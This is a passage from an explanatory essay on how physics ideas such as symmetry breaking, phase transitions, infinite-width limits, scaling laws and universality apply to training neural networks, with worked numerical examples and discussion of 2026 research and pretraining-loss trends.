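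The hidden layer does matter. With a single weight, the loss ½(s − w)² + (λ/2)w² has its minimum at w = s/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with the signal, and Ziyin and Ueda prove that linear regression never has a transition. With three weights in a row, all equal to w, the loss becomes

L = ½s² + (3λ/2)w² − sw³ + ½w⁶

The squared term outweighs the others when w is tiny, so zero is always a local minimum. At λ = 0.1, a second minimum becomes lower than the one at zero when s reaches about 0.36, and the best value of the product jumps from 0 to 0.18. Physicists call a jump like this a first-order transition and a continuous onset a second-order one. Gradient descent may not reach the lower minimum. Even with a signal of 1, three weights that all start at 0.05 shrink to zero.

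In Ziyin and Ueda's simulations, learning fell continuously to zero at a weight decay of about 0.45 in a network with one hidden layer, but jumped to zero at about 0.15 in a network with two. They report the same two kinds of transition in nonlinear networks of the same depths. Adding a second hidden layer therefore changes the kind of transition, while adding units to a single hidden layer does not.

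### One threshold for each thing learned

Real data contain many signals. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, studied linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They broke the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate directions, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. In medical data, for instance, one direction might link a group of symptoms to a group of test results. Under a condition on how the inputs vary together, the loss of a network with one hidden layer splits into independent parts, one for each direction:

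L_j = κ_jσ_j⁴ − 2(η_j − β)σ_j²

Here σ_j measures how strongly the network has learned direction j, η_j is the strength of that direction in the data, κ_j is a positive constant and β is the weight decay. This is the two-weight model again. In an example with strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the network learns nothing while β is above 0.95, then starts to learn each direction as β falls below that direction's strength. With more hidden layers, each σ_j jumps from zero.

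The σ's are a good set of higher-level variables. The function that a linear network computes depends only on the product of its weight matrices, so once that product is known, the individual weights don't help predict the output. Many settings of the weights give the same product. By Ladewig and colleagues' count, the weights of a network with 100 hidden units that has learned three directions can change in 294 independent ways without affecting its output or loss. Adding hidden units increases this number but does not change the thresholds.

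Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, used the same mathematics to study shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as green grass in pictures of cows. Developers try to suppress shortcuts by collecting data in several environments and penalizing features whose usefulness varies between them. Wang and colleagues describe a feature by two weights, the strength s of its signal and its sensitivity g to the environment. If λ is the weight decay and κ the strength of the extra penalty, the network learns the feature only if

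s² > λ(λ + κg)

When g = 0, this reduces to the threshold s = λ. Suppose λ = 0.1 and two features both have a signal of 0.5. The shortcut, with a sensitivity of 1, disappears when κ reaches 2.4. The stable feature, with a sensitivity of 0.1, lasts until κ reaches 24, so any penalty between those values removes only the shortcut.

This holds for penalties that grow with the square of a weight. Penalties that start at the fourth power shrink a learned feature but never remove it at any finite strength. Wang and colleagues sorted existing training methods by this difference. In simple models with a single feature, measured thresholds matched their formulas to within five millionths. The differences between methods persisted in nonlinear networks, but the thresholds changed.

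Wang and colleagues call the match with Lev Landau's theory of magnets a "mathematical isomorphism". In that theory, the energy of a magnet near its transition is a sum of even powers of the magnetization. Any smooth function that stays the same when its variable changes sign can be expanded this way, so the shared formula follows from the sign symmetry. It is not evidence that large numbers of parts are acting together, as spins do in a magnet.

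### Symmetry as a general account of training

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that changes of symmetry explain much of how networks learn. A network has a parameter symmetry if some change to its parameters leaves its output the same for every input. Swapping units and reversing signs are two examples. In an attention head, the query and key weights affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one set by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse has no effect.

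For each symmetry of this kind there are usually symmetric states, such as two identical units or a weight of zero. A network that starts exactly in a symmetric state behaves like a smaller network, and gradient descent cannot move it out of that state. If it starts close to one, the loss plateaus for a while. In the two-weight model, gradient descent near zero makes w grow at a rate of (s − λ)w, so a weight that starts at 0.001 changes very little at first, and most of its growth comes at the end.

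Ziyin and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate another one. They initialized its units to be almost identical and recorded when each pair of neighboring units moved apart by more than a set distance. These moments coincided with the sharp drops in the loss. The timing supports their account but doesn't by itself show that the separation caused the drops, since any network that learns something new must change its weights.

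Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed the symmetry. In a trained image classifier, the later layers often respond almost identically to all pictures of one class, which researchers call neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues found this effect in a standard classifier trained on small pictures in ten classes. When they altered the network so that its units were no longer interchangeable, pictures of the same class still produced clearly different activations.

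Weight decay can also restore a symmetry by making similar units merge. Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that, at a fixed strength of weight decay, a layer can contain only a limited number of distinct units, however wide it is, and they prove a special case. In their experiments, the number of dimensions a small network used stopped rising as the network got wider. Two image models with about 80 million and 300 million parameters also had similar amounts of symmetry in their attention layers. If the conjecture is right, widening a layer on a fixed task eventually adds only copies of existing units, which is close to the opposite of "more is different".

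A later version of the paper, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), concedes that symmetry may not always be necessary, and that it may not be enough by itself because most of the examples also need weight decay or noise. It cites Anderson for the idea that "different symmetries govern the universal laws at different scales of nature". Anderson had set that idea aside, because in his examples only the state of a large system loses symmetry.

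### How much data a copy head needs

In attention heads, the control parameter can be the amount of data. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, worked out how one head learns to copy the previous token. Language models use such heads as the first part of a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit predicts B after the next A.

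In the main example, each input is a row of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five, and the head must output the preceding token at every position. Lavie and colleagues calculated how probable each pattern of attention is after P training sequences. This probability depends almost entirely on two order parameters. One measures attention spread evenly over the whole row, and the other attention to the previous position.

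They compared two kinds of head. One, linear attention, uses the relevance scores directly, and these can be negative. Reversing the signs of both the scores and the weights that follow them leaves the output the same, so this head has the sign symmetry of the two-weight model. With very few training sequences, the head does nothing. The theory predicts that the symmetry breaks at about 23 sequences, when attention spread evenly across the tokens starts to grow continuously from zero. The head can then pick up which tokens are common in a sequence, but not their order. At about 320 sequences, copying begins to replace this even attention. This second change is gradual and breaks no further symmetry.

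Most language models instead use softmax attention, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Its loss landscape has two minima, one for nearly even attention and one for copying. At about 300 sequences, the copying minimum becomes the lower of the two and the loss drops abruptly. Networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, closely matched the theory's predictions for both kinds of head.

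The abrupt change in the softmax head is a first-order transition without spontaneous symmetry breaking. The head's weights cannot change sign, and the task favors the previous position from the start. In this respect the change is more like water boiling, which breaks no symmetry, than iron magnetizing.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that nothing measurable beforehand signals such a jump, whereas growing fluctuations precede a continuous transition. This is true for someone who watches only the loss, but their own formula predicts that the jump will happen at a number of sequences that grows roughly as L(ln L)² for rows of length L. Someone who knew which two patterns were competing could have used the formula to forecast the jump.

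### A signal through 100 layers

In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026) designed networks with a symmetry that acts on the activations. The activations in the inner layers are complex numbers, which one can picture as arrows with a length and a direction. They restricted these layers so that turning all the incoming arrows by the same angle turns all the outgoing arrows by that angle. The first and last layers have no such restriction, and the task, recognizing pictures of clothing, has nothing to do with rotation.

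The control parameter is σ_W, the spread of the random initial weights. The order parameter c is the average squared length of the arrows deep inside the network. When c is small, each layer multiplies it by about σ_W². At σ_W = 0.9, this factor is 0.81, and 100 layers shrink c more than a billionfold. All inputs end up at zero, the only state that rotation leaves unchanged. Above σ_W = 1, the arrows grow until the nonlinear function limits their length. This breaks the symmetry, because rotating the input also rotates the output.

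Symmetric networks with 100 layers began to learn almost exactly where the symmetry broke. This is expected, because a network cannot learn when its activations die out. Ordinary networks of the same depth, however, trained poorly even with large initial weights, because large random weights scramble their inputs. Developers of ordinary networks therefore usually have to set σ_W precisely at the border between fading and scrambling, or add components that stabilize the signal. In the symmetric network, the average angle between the activations for two different inputs stays the same from layer to layer, so some information gets through over a wide range of σ_W. Iqbal and colleagues compare this angle to a Goldstone mode.

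They also point out that, unlike the spins of a magnet, the units in their network are not related to each other by a symmetry, so in their view it makes little sense to ask whether units are "aligned". Their c measures whether the signal survives, not cooperation among units.

### Attention heads with different jobs

In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) looked for broken symmetry in BERT-6, a six-layer language model trained to fill in missing tokens. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which start with different random weights. Rosner and colleagues note that if the heads in a layer started with identical weights and training had no randomness, they would stay identical and the model would learn almost nothing.

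They trained a classifier to predict missing tokens from the outputs of all 12 heads in the last layer, then silenced some heads. The table gives the number of tokens the classifier got right at least once and its average accuracy on those tokens.

| Active heads | Tokens recognized | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

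Two heads together recognize more than twice as many tokens as one head, and four heads recognize more than four times as many. Rosner and colleagues call this cooperation. They consider each head's focus on its own subset of tokens a spontaneous symmetry breaking, since nothing in the training assigned tokens to heads. They report the same effect for single nodes, which are the 64 individual outputs of a head. With one node active, the classifier recognized about 3.7 tokens, with an average accuracy of 0.405.

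The division of labor looks less neat in other figures from the study. Tested one at a time, the 12 heads together recognized 13,243 of the 28,273 different tokens in the test data. Twelve heads that each recognized a random 3,507 tokens would have covered about 22,500. The real heads therefore overlap heavily, probably because they all recognize common tokens. Nodes chosen at random from different heads also did about as well as the same number from one head, which suggests that a head is not a particularly meaningful part for this purpose.

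The result for single nodes is even weaker. With one node active, the classifier predicted one of the same three or four tokens in almost every case, and only about 3 percent of those predictions were right. A classifier that always predicted "the" would be right every time the missing token was "the".

The study also compares parts of one trained model, not models of different sizes. The classifier had learned to use all 12 heads together, so it was bound to do badly with 11 of them silenced. A model trained from the start with one head per layer might do much better than 0.043. Rosner and colleagues caution that they tested one architecture on a small dataset.

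In *More is different in AI* (2026), Ido Kanter, one of the physicists behind the BERT-6 study, argued that, in terms of information, physics is a case of "More is the Same" and AI a case of "More is Different". In an ordinary magnet, watching one spin over time reveals the state of the whole, so a second spin adds no information. In a spin glass, neither one spin nor many reveal the overall equilibrium state. In a trained network, even one node carries some information about the task, and more nodes carry more. Bar-Ilan University's *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026) attributes this to the way the network is organized, with nodes that specialize and work together.

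Kanter uses "different" in another sense than Anderson did. For Anderson, a magnet was a case of "more is different" because the whole has a property and a kind of order that a few atoms lack. In this order, one spin reveals the state of all the others, which is why one number, the magnetization, can replace a long list of spins. Kanter counts the same fact as a sign that more is the same. His criterion also counts as "different" some things that Anderson would hardly have found interesting, such as a telephone directory. Each page adds information that the other pages lack, but describing a thicker directory requires no new concepts.

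Anderson's writing gives some support for treating specialization as symmetry breaking. *On emergence from the perspective of physical science* (2017) quotes a definition he gave in 1984, in which a symmetric state becomes unstable and "special relationships" form among the particles. Attention heads that start out alike and take on complementary jobs could fit that definition. In the 1972 essay, however, he placed specialization of function well beyond crystals and called the idea speculative.

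Magnetization makes a system simpler to describe, but attention heads become less alike as they specialize, so a full account has to list the job each one does. Permutation symmetry explains why the list could have come out in any order, but not which jobs are on it, since those depend on the data. A higher-level description of a specialized network would therefore need variables for the jobs, such as copying the previous token, that the symmetry alone does not supply.

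### The physical checklist

The table applies the earlier checklist for symmetry breaking to each case.

| Case | Symmetry | Order parameter | Control parameter | Sharper with size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, or one hidden linear layer | Reversing signs | Weight or strength of a learned direction | Signal or weight decay | No, sharp at any width |
| Shortcut and stable features | Reversing signs | Weight on the feature | Strength of the penalty | No, sharp with two weights |
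| Small network imitating another | Swapping units | Distance between units | None, followed over training time | Not tested |
| Copy head, linear attention | Reversing signs | Even attention | Training sequences | Yes, in theory |
| Copy head, softmax attention | None that breaks spontaneously | Attention to the previous token | Training sequences | Yes, in theory |
| Network with rotation symmetry | Turning all activations | Size of deep activations | Spread of initial weights | Yes, with more layers |
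| Heads in BERT-6 | Swapping heads | None defined | None varied | Not tested |

The copy head with linear attention is the most similar to the magnet. In that theory, the probability of an attention pattern contains an exponent proportional to the row length L, just as the exponent for the magnet contains the number of spins. Longer rows should therefore make the transition sharper. Lavie and colleagues checked that the threshold moves as predicted when they changed the row length and the vocabulary, but that check doesn't measure how sharp the transition is.

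For the network with rotation symmetry, the large number is its depth. At σ_W = 0.99, c shrinks by a factor of σ_W² per layer, which adds up to about sevenfold over 100 layers and about 500-million-fold over 1,000. The border between fading and surviving signals therefore narrows as layers are added. The number of units per layer matters much less, and the theory already matched simulations with 16 units per layer.

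Iqbal and Welling, in *Topological defects propagate information in deep neural networks*, come closer to testing the effect of size directly. They trained a small network whose internal activations can settle into either of two equivalent states, which break a reversal symmetry. When they added noise at every layer, the broken symmetry disappeared at a continuous transition, and the network's error showed signs of changing with system size as physicists expect near such a transition. The network was a toy model built for one image task.

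Anderson's mechanism needs many parts, because only a large system stays in a less symmetric state for long and changes sharply from one kind of state to another. Yet two weights trained without noise have both properties. A sharp change in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network's size caused it, even when a symmetry breaks. To show that size matters, researchers would have to train networks of several widths with realistic noise, measure the same order parameter in each run, and check whether the transition narrows as the networks get wider.

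## Laws for whole networks: wide limits and scaling laws

Most of the transitions that physicists have found in training come from networks with a few weights or a single attention head. An effective theory of the kind Anderson's argument calls for would have to cover whole networks. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is forming. They want learning mechanics to start from the rules of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, although it need not describe everything about a network. They give five lines of evidence:

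1. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Linear networks, for example, learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
2. Networks become simpler to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width.
3. Some aggregate quantities, including the loss, follow simple empirical laws.
4. Theorists can work out how to adjust some training settings, such as the step size, when a network grows.
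5. Networks with different architectures and training data often behave alike.

One empirical law predicts the sharpness of the loss from the step size η, a single number that the developer chooses. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction, and it depends on the entire list of weights. Suppose the loss along that direction is ½hw², where h is the sharpness. A step of gradient descent changes w to (1 − ηh)w, so if h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. When a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there while training continues, because the overshooting pushes the weights toward flatter regions. With η = 0.01, for example, it settles near 200.

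### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. Letting the width go to infinity is the closest counterpart to the large-size limit in physics.

In a network with one hidden layer of n units, unit k contributes c_k = a_kφ(w_kx) to the output for input x. Before training, the contributions are random numbers of roughly size 1, positive or negative. Most of them cancel, so their sum is typically about √n in size. Dividing the sum by √n or by n keeps the output from growing with the width.

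Whether we divide the sum of the n units' contributions by √n or by n determines if the units learn anything. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1 and every unit's contribution changes by the same amount δ. If we divide by √n, the output changes by nδ/√n = √n δ, so with a million units δ only needs to be 0.001. If we divide by n, the output changes by nδ/n = δ, so δ has to be 1 at any width. Each unit of a very wide network therefore stays almost exactly as its random starting weights made it when we divide by √n, but has to change as much as it would in a narrow network when we divide by n.

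The first scaling leads to a complete theory of training. Because the weights hardly move, the slopes of the output with respect to the weights hardly change either. The neural tangent kernel combines these slopes:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of the output f for input x. The kernel measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. If the loss is half the squared error, a small step changes the output by

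Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′)

where the sum runs over the training examples x′ and y′ is the correct output for each. For a thousand examples, the kernel is a table of a million numbers, however many weights the network has. At infinite width, this table follows from the architecture and stays fixed throughout training. Anyone who knows the kernel and the network's initial outputs can predict what it will learn, and the individual weights add nothing.

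The drawback is that the theory describes a network with frozen features. Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how much data a real network needs, because real networks adapt their features to the data.

Features keep changing under the second scaling, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended to deep networks in 2021 as the maximal update parameterization, or μP. An infinitely wide network with this scaling behaves much like the mean-field magnet, in which every spin responds to the average of all the others. A theorist has to track the distribution of the network's units, but not what any particular unit does. Simon and colleagues report that every scaling that neither explodes nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits, one where features stay frozen and one where they are learned.

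The difference also appears in networks of ordinary size. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

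### Tuning a wide network on a narrow one

The step size η is called the learning rate. Developers usually find a good value by trial and error, which is too expensive for the largest models. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate changes with the width, so a value found on a small model is wrong for a large one.

The reason is easiest to see with the optimizer Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η per step. A hidden unit that adds up n inputs has n weights. If their changes all push its sum in the same direction, the sum changes by about nη, which doubles when the width doubles. μP therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. It leaves the embedding layer's learning rate unchanged because that layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't add anything up across the width. A developer going from a width of 256 to 4,096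 would cut the learning rate of the hidden layers sixteenfold. With these adjustments built in, the same base learning rate works at both widths.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers have validated the method on language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it up to 10 billion. Mathematical proofs cover much less. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer to mean that the best base learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows, and notes that earlier arguments for transfer in multilayer networks were only heuristic. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), a proof by Soufiane Hayou covers deep linear networks. The same paper adds that transfer is useful only if the best rate also converges quickly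 compared with the network's performance.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, measured how much a network's loss rises when it is trained with the learning rate that is best for an infinitely wide network. They compared this extra loss with the gap in loss between the network and an infinitely wide one. In their fit for μP, the ratio of the extra loss to the gap is proportional to the width to the power −2.64, so doubling the width cuts the ratio about sixfold.

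Kalra and Barkeshli also found that the success of μP reveals less about the infinite-width limit than it seems to. The derivation assumes that the width is large compared with the number of training steps, that the dataset stays fixed as the network grows, and that weight changes line up fully with the activations they act on. Real training violates all three assumptions. μP differs from the standard scaling in four ways, so they tried all 16 combinations and found that the embedding layer's learning rate accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Raising it made the standard scaling transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it made μP unstable.

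The counting argument about which layers add up their inputs still holds after this result, since it is the reason for giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate. The more specific claim that a real network's training closely follows the infinite limit needs other evidence. The benefit may also fade during training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that found the benefit mainly in the early stages and found that extending it required changes to weight decay.

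### How closely different widths agree

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the limit more directly. They trained networks of many widths under μP and compared their losses, their answers on individual test examples and their internal activations. The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task:

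| Task | Training | Width needed for near agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-5m) | One pass through 5 million images | About 128 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) | One pass | About 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that developers use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

The agreement extended beyond the average loss. Wide networks gave nearly the same scores to the same test image, and their attention heads attended to nearly the same tokens. Before training, the inputs to the units of an image classifier followed a bell curve. Training changed the shape of this curve, which rules out the frozen limit, and the new shape was almost identical across widths, which shows that the networks had learned in the same way.

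On harder tasks, networks of different widths diverged as training went on, with narrow networks falling behind first. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. First, a narrow network depends more on its random starting weights, but averaging the outputs of several such networks removes this effect. Second, narrow networks have a bias that remains after averaging, so a large group of them still did worse than a single wide network. This bias was usually the larger effect.

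They traced the bias in a simple network with frozen features. Its loss is a sum of patterns that it learns at different speeds:

L(t) = Σ y_k² e^(−2λ_kt)

where y_k² is pattern k's share of the task and λ_k is its speed. The speeds barely depended on the width, but narrower networks had more of the task in slow patterns. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a fast pattern with λ = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.1. By t = 5, the fast pattern has all but vanished from the loss, while 37 percent of the slow one remains. If a wide network has 10 percent of the task in the slow pattern and a narrow one has 20 percent, the narrow network's loss is now twice as high.

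Theory predicts that the gap between a network of width n and an infinitely wide one shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Vyas and colleagues found that late in training the gap shrank in proportion to 1/n^a, where the exponent a differed between tasks and was not close to 1. The losses still appeared to converge, but no existing calculation gave the rate.

For the quantities that do agree, a network of width 1,000 trained on the small pictures can be used to predict one of width 10,000, much as four litres of air can be used to predict the behaviour of four thousand. The infinite limit does introduce a concept above the level of weights, the distribution of units in a layer, but that concept is already useful at a width of 128, and further widening requires no new one. This is evidence that describing trained networks requires higher-level terms, and that making the networks wider does not by itself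 change which terms are needed.

Many theorists go further and treat real networks as rough approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to a computer simulation of a fluid, which gets more accurate as its grid gets finer. On this view, finite size saves money but usually makes a network worse. They say that a general benefit of finite size, one that nothing else could provide, would refute the hypothesis. Vyas and colleagues found that some groups of narrow networks beat groups of wider ones when trained repeatedly on 50,000 pictures, half of them with wrong labels. But stopping training earlier might give the same protection from wrong labels, so this result is not enough to refute the hypothesis.

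A more serious limitation is that Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed as they increased width, whereas developers usually give larger models more data. If width goes to infinity first, a network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, and the theory can no longer describe how loss depends on model size. Theorists therefore also study limits in which width and data grow together at a fixed ratio. Batterman made a similar point about magnets, where the result depends on whether the number of spins or the temperature reaches its limit first.

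### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe what happens when models and datasets both grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the cost of a finite model and the third the cost of finite data. A and B set the size of these costs, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

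Suppose, with invented constants, that E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,200 and α = β = ⅓. A model with one billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens has a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. With eight times as many parameters, the second term halves and the loss falls to 2.3. With eight times as much data as well, the loss falls to 2.1, but training takes about 64 times the original computation. A model with infinitely many parameters trained on the original 27 billion tokens would also reach only 2.1.

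A loss of L corresponds to a perplexity of e^L. At a loss of 2.5, perplexity is about 12, as if the model were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 2.1, it is about 8.

The law is an effective law in the sense that two numbers stand in for billions of weights. A developer can fit it to small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. But the constants hold only for a particular architecture, data mix, optimizer and optimizer settings. The law also gives only the average loss over all tokens, not what the model will be able to do. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

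Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Boyle's law, which people found by measuring gases long before physicists derived it from the motion of molecules. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture. Some candidate explanations trace the exponents to the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and others to the distribution of skills, with a few common and many rare. The optimizer may also affect them. The rules of training are all known, but nobody can yet take the constructionist step of deriving the exponents from them.

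### A faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's figures show how much depends on the recipe. Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that AI companies should track perplexity as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the change, and by about 0.07 in the more than three years before it.

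A scaling law with fixed constants predicts the opposite for steady growth. In the example above, the part of the loss above the floor is 0.8. Each eightfold increase in parameters and data halves it, so successive increases lower the loss by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If a developer makes these increases at regular intervals, progress slows. If the loss falls faster than this, then the models must have grown faster, the recipe must have changed or the measurements must be misleading.

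The first two explanations could both be right. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On this account, the company solved the problem in early 2026, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. gw does not claim to know this, but considers it the default until someone offers a better explanation.

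The measurements are also open to some doubt. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 200 tokens instead of 250, an equally good model's loss per token is 25 percent higher. The published figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz still doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

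None of this refutes scaling laws, because time is not a variable in them. A law fitted under one recipe predicts the approximate loss for a given number of parameters and tokens, provided the architecture, kind of data and settings stay the same. It cannot predict what researchers will invent. It may not even show which of two recipes to prefer, since some inventions help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new architecture saves only a tenth of the computation in small training runs but quadruples efficiency in runs 100,000 times larger. A developer who compared the two recipes only on small models would see little reason to switch.

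The floor E is another weak point, because two fits can agree closely on every model anyone has trained and still give different values for it. If a model's loss is 2.1, a floor of 1.7 leaves 0.4 to gain and a floor of 1.5 leaves 0.6. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the floor among the problems that Pachocki himself acknowledged.

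Even a perfect law for the loss would miss much of what makes current models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who co-wrote an influential early paper on scaling laws, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He values the loss as a forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to later stages of training. So even when the loss is known, the rest of a model's history still matters for predicting what the finished model can do.

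### Quantities that training conserves

Some laws of training follow from symmetry and need no fitted constants. One example comes from the network with two weights, whose output is uvx, when it is trained without weight decay. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged, as does any other rescaling whose factors cancel. This is a continuous symmetry, unlike reversing the signs of the weights. In physics, Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry of a system's laws to a conserved quantity. For example, symmetry in time leads to the conservation of energy.

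The corresponding quantity here is u² − v². Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv, gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

du/dt = −gv and dv/dt = −gu

so u² − v² changes at the rate 2u(−gv) − 2v(−gu) = 0. Suppose u starts at 3 and v at 0, and the network has to learn to multiply by 20. Many pairs of weights have a product of 20, but u² − v² starts at 9 and must remain 9. The weights therefore end at u = 5 and v = 4, and we know this without following a single step of training.

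The same holds for deep linear networks. If W_ℓ is the table of weights in layer ℓ and ᵀ means exchanging its rows and columns, then

W_ℓW_ℓᵀ − W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1}

stays constant under gradient flow. Simon and colleagues explain that researchers first noticed this as a curiosity of linear networks, then traced it to symmetry and found similar quantities in nonlinear ones. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, each hidden unit has its own conserved quantity: the sum of its squared incoming weights, including the bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Attention heads have conserved quantities too, because rotating the query and key weights together leaves their product unchanged.

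These laws can be derived from the lower-level rules in a few lines and hold at any width, so reconstruction succeeds here. But they explain little about what a network learns. In the example, the conserved value of 9 determines how the product of 20 is split between the two weights, but the product itself comes from the data.

Actual training follows them only approximately. With a step of finite size η, each update multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g². At η = 0.01, each update removes 4 percent of the difference when g is 20, as it is at the start of the example, but only 0.01 percent once g has fallen to 1. Weight decay of strength λ has a more lasting effect because it shrinks the difference as e^(−2λt), so after long enough training the two weights end up equal in size, whatever their starting values.

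## Universality: which details of a network stop mattering

Wide limits and scaling laws mostly compare networks of one design at different sizes. Physicists have found a stronger regularity near phase transitions, where materials made of quite different parts follow the same law with the same exponent. They call this universality, and it is their best explanation of how a theory can work without most of the underlying details. Researchers also use the word for neural networks, but some of the results they apply it to are much stronger than others.

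### Why fluids and magnets agree

Heating a liquid and its vapor in a sealed container brings their densities closer together, until the difference disappears at a critical temperature, T_c. Just below T_c, the difference is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent, a power that describes how a quantity changes close to a transition. The magnetization of a magnet disappears in the same way.

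Experimenters have measured β as about 0.327 for sulfur hexafluoride, a heavy gas, and about 0.335 for manganese fluoride, a crystal whose spins point up or down along one axis. These values agree within measurement error, even though the gas has its transition at about 46°C and the crystal at about −206°C, and the forces between their parts have little in common.

The renormalization group explains the agreement by coarse-graining a system repeatedly. A simple example starts with a long list of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Adding them in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 gives a list half as long with the same standard deviation. Each round divides the lopsidedness of the distribution by √2 and halves its excess of extreme values. After 20 rounds that excess is a millionth of what it was, and the numbers follow a bell curve whatever distribution they came from.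 The average, however, grows by a factor of √2 each round, so an average of 0.001 becomes about 1.

Physicists call a detail irrelevant if it shrinks under repeated coarse-graining and relevant if it grows. In a magnet, each round of coarse-graining replaces blocks of spins with single spins and works out how the new spins interact. The shape of the lattice and the exact range of the forces matter less with each round, while the gap between the magnet's temperature and its transition temperature grows. In a three-dimensional magnet with blocks two spins wide, the gap roughly triples per round. If the magnet starts 0.1 percent from its transition, about six rounds take it well away, so its spins are correlated over very roughly 2⁶, or 64, spins. This correlation length therefore grows as the magnet approaches the transition, with an exponent of ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. Materials that differ only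 in irrelevant details have the same exponent because their gaps grow by the same factor each round.

Systems that share their critical exponents for this reason form a universality class. Few details can move a system into another class. One is the number of dimensions, since β is 1/8 for a flat sheet of up-or-down spins. Another is the symmetry of the order parameter, since β is about 0.37 in three dimensions if the spins can point in any direction. In the mean-field magnet, where every spin responds to all the others, β is 1/2.

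Simon and colleagues use the renormalization group as one analogy for the similarities they see among neural networks. To make it more than an analogy, researchers would need to find a quantity that changes near a transition, measure an exponent that describes the change, and show that different architectures have the same exponent. They would also need to explain which details are irrelevant and why, because two systems can have the same exponent by coincidence.

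### Random networks at the edge of chaos

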